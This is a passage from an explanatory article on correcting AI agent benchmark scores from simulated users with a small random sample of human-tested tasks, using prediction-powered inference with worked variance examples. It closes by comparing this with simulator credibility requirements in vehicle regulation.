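Suppose an agent succeeds on 76% of several thousand tasks with simulated users. The developer picks 100 of the tasks at random and runs them again with people in place of the simulated users. The agent succeeds on 64 with people and 74 with simulated users. The simulation overstates success by ten points on these tasks, so the corrected score is 76 + (64 − 74) = 66%.

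Why 66% and not simply the 64% measured with people? Rearranging the formula gives:

corrected score = H + (S − P) = 64 + (76 − 74) = 66%

The simulated users' success rate was two points lower on the 100 sampled tasks than on the full set, which suggests that the sample was a little harder than average. The correction adds those two points back. It uses nothing else from the simulator, so the simulator's average bias doesn't matter here. If the simulator had overstated success by 20 points everywhere instead of ten, S and P would both be ten points higher and the answer would still be 66%. The simulated users only need to do better or worse on the same tasks as people do.

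### When the correction helps

The correction also adds noise, because the simulated results on the sample vary by chance. With many more simulated tasks than human ones, and n tasks in the human sample, the two variances are approximately:

human sample alone: Var(h) / n

full correction: [Var(h) + Var(s) − 2Cov(h, s)] / n

Here h and s are the outcomes of the same task with a person and with a simulated user. The correction gives a more precise answer only if Var(s) is less than 2Cov(h, s). If the two outcomes have the same variance v and a correlation of ρ, this condition becomes v < 2ρv, or ρ > 0.5. If the correlation is below 0.5, the developer would do better to ignore the simulator and report the 64%.

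A weight λ avoids the loss:

corrected score = H + λ(S − P)

Setting λ = 1 applies the full correction, while λ = 0 gives the human result alone. *PPI++* (2023) gives a way to choose λ from the data. When the variances are equal and there are many simulated tasks, the best λ is the correlation. If the correlation is 0.3, the corrected score in the example is 64 + 0.3 × 2 = 64.6%.

The next table shows the standard error of each estimate in the example, in percentage points, treating the variances as equal.

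| Correlation | Human sample alone | Full correction | Best weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.8 | 6.8 | 4.8 |
| 0.3 | 4.8 | 5.7 | 4.6 |
| 0.5 | 4.8 | 4.8 | 4.2 |
| 0.7 | 4.8 | 3.7 | 3.4 |

At a correlation of 0.7, the best weight makes 100 human-tested tasks about as informative as 196 without a simulator. At 0.3, they are only about as informative as 110. Estimating the weight from a small sample adds error. Song and colleagues cite a result that, for normally distributed data, the weighted estimate is better than the estimate from the human sample alone only if the correlation exceeds 1/√(n − 2). This threshold is about 0.10 for 100 tasks and 0.24 for 20.

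A simulator can match the overall success rate seen with people even if its outcomes don't correlate with human outcomes, so Kantharuban and Mueller measure the two separately. For example, a simulator could reproduce their agent's 61% success rate with people but on an unrelated set of tasks. The simulated and human outcomes would then match in only 52% of pairs and have zero correlation, so the simulator would be useless for correction even though it matched the success rate exactly.

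For US participants, the success rates that Seshadri and colleagues published for their 18 retail tasks imply a correlation of roughly 0.2 to 0.4 between one human conversation and one simulated conversation on the same task. With a correlation that low, the full correction would have made the estimate less precise. Averaging five simulated conversations per task removes some of the simulator's randomness and raises the correlation to between 0.3 and 0.6. This is an easy improvement because simulated conversations cost little. But the researchers chose those tasks to cover every difficulty level evenly, so other benchmarks could give quite different figures.

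### What the human sample must be like

The method makes no assumption about the quality of the simulator, but it depends heavily on the human sample. The human-tested tasks must be drawn at random from the full set. If the developer picks short tasks to save money, the measured bias applies only to short tasks. If frustrated participants quit and the developer discards their sessions, H is too high. Changing the weight won't correct this, and neither will using only the human sample, because the error is in H itself.

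Song and colleagues also warn against "double-dipping", using the same human data to build the predictor and to correct it. This is easy to do by accident with user simulators. If a simulator uses profiles drawn from the participants' own conversations, as in SimulatorArena, it will probably agree with people better on the human-tested tasks than on the rest. The confidence interval will then be too narrow, and the corrected score may also be wrong.

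Because simulator bias can differ between agents, a developer can't reuse one agent's correction for another. To compare two agents, people have to try both, and the developer can then apply the same formula to the difference between the agents on each task. Bias can also differ between groups of customers. If it is larger for speakers of African American Vernacular English, for example, an overall correction would not fully correct the score for them, and the developer would need a separate sample of those speakers.

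*Probe What-If Worlds Before You Ship* (2026) cites work from 2025 and 2026 that uses human data to help analyse synthetic responses. Arena's researchers already knew the method, since Anastasios Angelopoulos is an author of both the original paper and the perturbation study. But that study only grades simulators and doesn't correct any agent's score.

### Credibility rules for driving simulators

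Driving researchers usually correct the simulator instead of the score, as Liu and colleagues do when they adjust simulated drivers' mistakes to match crash statistics. Prediction-powered inference would need real outcomes for the driving system under test. Crashes happen only a few times per million miles, so collecting enough of them would mean driving the distances that simulation is supposed to replace. Service agents, by contrast, fail often enough for 100 conversations to be informative.

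Vehicle regulators also ask for evidence about the simulator itself. Under the EU's Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, which sets approval rules for the driving systems of fully automated vehicles, a manufacturer may submit simulation results but must show that the simulation tools are credible. The test-method guidelines from UNECE, the UN body that hosts international negotiations on vehicle rules, take the same approach. Both documents cover what the tools can do, how accurately they reproduce real data, whether their data and algorithms are sound, what training their users need, and whether they suit the purpose.

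Part of this evidence comes from running the same manoeuvre on a test track and in simulation. If a car brakes for a dummy pedestrian in both, engineers can compare its speed, deceleration and the distance at which it stops. This is a good test of the simulated brakes, tyres and sensors, but a much weaker test of simulated people, because the people on a test track are usually dummies or drivers following a script. In the cut-in test that Liu and colleagues designed, the other car keeps a constant speed once it starts to change lanes and does not react to the automated car. They chose this partly because it is easy to do on a track. They fitted the starting gaps and speeds to recordings of human driving, but a match between track and simulation would not show how a real driver responds after cutting in.

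The formal rules are therefore strongest on the physical parts of the simulation. Liu and colleagues also judge that there is still no systematic programme for testing automated vehicles, especially one run by independent testers, and that companies disclose little about their own test procedures.

Jain and Sandhu point out that current agent benchmarks score the agent but do not directly measure whether the simulated user did its job. Zhou, Sun and colleagues suggest using their index to audit a simulator before deployment, but benchmark developers don't have to do this. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to test them against metrics and thresholds set in advance, but it has no rule specifically about simulated users. A provider whose tests rely on them therefore does not face the explicit credibility assessment that a car manufacturer does.
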